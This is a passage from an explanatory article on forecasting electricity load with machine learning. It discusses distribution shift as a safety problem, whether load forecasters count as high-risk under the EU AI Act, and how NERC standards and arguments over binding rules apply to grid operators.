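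A day-ahead load forecast falls between these categories. Staff have hours to review it, but the scheduling program then schedules power stations as if the approved number were certain. Staff who have accepted the forecast every morning for a year may not check it carefully on the day it is wrong.

Forecasts for the next few minutes are much closer to automatic control. Operators such as PJM and ERCOT recalculate the output of power stations about every five minutes, which leaves no time to check each forecast. Errors in these forecasts are usually small because load changes little in five minutes. Any imbalance also quickly changes the grid's frequency, so other automatic controls can correct it. A day-ahead error does not show up this way until the day itself, when it is too late to start slow power stations. Day-ahead load forecasts may therefore be able to do the most harm, even though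 staff supervise them most closely.

### Distribution shift as an AI safety problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five research problems about accidents with machine learning systems, including robustness to distributional shift. The paper warns that a model in unfamiliar conditions is often both wrong and confident. One of its examples is an autonomous system that overloads a power grid because it wrongly classifies a region as short of electricity.

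They reviewed several remedies. To correct for covariate shift, a developer can reweight the training data:

weight of a training day = probability of its conditions in use / probability of its conditions in training

If cold days are three times as common in use as in training, each cold day in the training data counts three times. This reweighting fails for the −15 °C night on the invented grid, because the training data contain no such night. They also pointed to methods from econometrics that need only part of a model to be correct, and asked what a system should do once it detects unfamiliar conditions. The options included asking a person and falling back on a cautious action, and grid operators use both.

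In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues extended the agenda by putting more weight on rare extreme events and treating monitoring as a research problem separate from robustness. That separation makes sense for forecasting, because an operator may be able to detect a break long before anyone can build a model that withstands it.

Work on infrastructure has since taken up both robustness, through stress tests such as TS-Fault, and monitoring, the main subject of CISA's guidance. CISA describes "model drift" as a loss of accuracy over time when a model receives data that its training data didn't represent. This description fits gradual change better than a lockdown or a storm. CISA also recommends regular performance reviews, but these are too infrequent to catch an abrupt break.

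### Is a load forecaster a "safety component"?

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Under Annex III, these include AI systems intended as safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Whether these duties apply to a load forecaster depends on the meaning of "safety component".

*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that a component can meet the definition either because it fulfils a safety function or because its failure would endanger people or property. A load forecaster's purpose is to schedule power stations economically and reliably, which is not obviously a safety function. It seems more likely to qualify under the second criterion, because a forecast that is too low can contribute to a power cut, and a power cut in extreme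 cold can kill people.

The Commission takes a narrower view. Another law firm's briefing, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, summarises the draft guidelines of May 2026. A system is high-risk under this heading only if it meets three conditions together:

- Its provider intends it as a safety component.
- It serves the management and operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
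- The organisation using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

A national grid operator is likely to meet the last two conditions, but a small electricity trader may not be a critical entity. The first condition is decisive because a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes systems that only inform staff or improve efficiency.

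The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples that come very close to the question:

| AI system | High-risk? | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts energy demand to optimise the grid | No | Core safety functions are handled separately |
| Predicts consumption as an assistant | No | No direct safety function |
| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | No | No direct link to potential harm |
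| Warns the control centre of likely outages | No | One precaution among several, and staff decide |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes | None |
| Predicts sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | Meets the definition |

Under this guidance, an ordinary load forecaster is not a safety component. A forecasting system can still be one, as the sewage example shows. The classification depends on how directly a wrong forecast leads to harm.

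Winter Storm Elliott partly supports the Commission's reasoning, because PJM and TVA had similar percentage forecast errors but only TVA disconnected customers. The imbalance example is harder to defend, because the Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead market participants, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but still finds no direct link to harm.

Safety functions are only partly separate from forecasting. Operating reserve, for example, can fail together with the forecast if an operator sizes it from past forecast errors. The case for treating a load forecasting system as a safety component is stronger if the system also sets the reserve. It is also stronger if a system disconnects customers automatically when it predicts a shortage, because no one would check the prediction before customers lost power.

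The Commission's reasons are not entirely consistent either. It excludes the outage-warning system partly because the grid can operate without it, but includes a detector of heavy vehicles on weak bridges even though it notes that bridges can be managed without one. No operator could schedule a grid without a load forecast, so the exclusion for optional precautions doesn't fit a load forecaster. But the recitals of the Act seem to weigh against treating a load forecaster as a safety component, since they describe infrastructure safety components as systems that the infrastructure can function without.

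These answers could change, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless expects national authorities to follow the guidelines. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

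### What the duties would require

If a load forecaster counted as high-risk, most of the duties in Articles 8 to 27 of the Act would apply, and several match the safeguards above. Article 10 requires training data that represent the conditions of use well enough for the system's purpose. PJM's three-year window, which contained no severe cold, might have been hard to defend under that rule. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it automatically, and override it.

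Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. For systems that keep learning while in operation, it requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The Texas customers who cut their use when the published forecast is high create this kind of feedback loop, because an adaptive model then learns from load that its own forecast has lowered.

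Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it, assign competent staff to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. A grid operator that develops its own model would also have the provider's duties. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, within two days if the system caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It isn't clear that a three-hour rolling blackout would count as irreversible.

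The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, moved the start date of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new date is fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. The duties have not changed, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

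Systems already in use on that date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Refitting the same model to new data is probably not a significant change of design, but replacing an additive model with a time-series foundation model probably is. The exemption gives operators a reason to keep an old model longer than they should when replacing it might count as a significant change.

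### Binding standards and voluntary guidance in North America

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory, and violations can lead to fines of more than $1 million a day. The standards regulate what an operator does, whatever kind of model it uses. TOP-002 requires each operator responsible for balancing supply and demand to have a plan for the next day that covers expected demand and reserves. Since October 2025, it has also required methods for identifying periods of extreme cold, and for setting an adequate reserve margin and producing a five-day hourly forecast for those periods.

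This comes closer to regulating load forecasts than the AI Act does, and it applies equally to forecasts made by neural network, by regression or by hand. But it sets no limit on forecast error and prescribes no test of the model, so an operator could comply in full and still forecast 7% too low.

NERC has so far given only advice on AI. Its 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations creates no duties, and CISA's guidance is also voluntary. The CISA guidance focuses on machine learning and large language models, but CISA notes that operators can also apply it to traditional statistical models. This matters because EDF's additive model and ERCOT's regressions can fail after a break, just as a neural network can.

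NERC sometimes uses advice as a step towards a standard. Its guideline on large loads such as data centres is not binding. *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, by Texas RE, which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, describes that guideline as a bridge to mandatory standards that NERC plans to file with FERC by the end of 2026. NERC could do the same for AI in control rooms if it found that operators were ignoring its advice.

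### Arguments over binding rules

Supporters of binding rules can cite the history of frost protection at power stations. After a cold spell caused blackouts in Texas in February 2011, FERC and NERC recommended that owners protect their stations against freezing. The recommendations were voluntary, many owners did too little, and similar failures occurred on a much larger scale in Winter Storm Uri ten years later. NERC has since made preparation for cold weather mandatory. This example concerns equipment rather than forecasts, but the incentives are similar because the operator pays for extra reserves and testing every year, while customers bear most of the losses from a rare blackout.

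One argument against AI-specific rules is that they target the wrong thing, because strict rules for machine learning would encourage operators to keep simpler models that also fail after a regime change. Paperwork for each model change would also slow the updates that a regime change requires. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the Commission deliberately kept the high-risk category narrow so that the duties apply only where there is a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

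A limit on forecast errors would be simple to enforce, but operators could easily game it. If regulators penalized only forecasts that were too low, operators could raise every forecast, a practice Hong and Lee call "fake safety". If regulators penalized the average error, operators would tune their models to ordinary days. Severe events are also so rare that a regulator might wait years to find out whether an operator had complied.

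Rules about preparation avoid most of these problems and can apply to any type of model. A regulator could require operators, before each winter, to run their current models on the worst days on record and report the errors. This would not have revealed the effect of the first lockdown, because no earlier day was comparable. But PJM would have had to show, before December 2022, how well models trained on three mild years could forecast the cold of January 2014.
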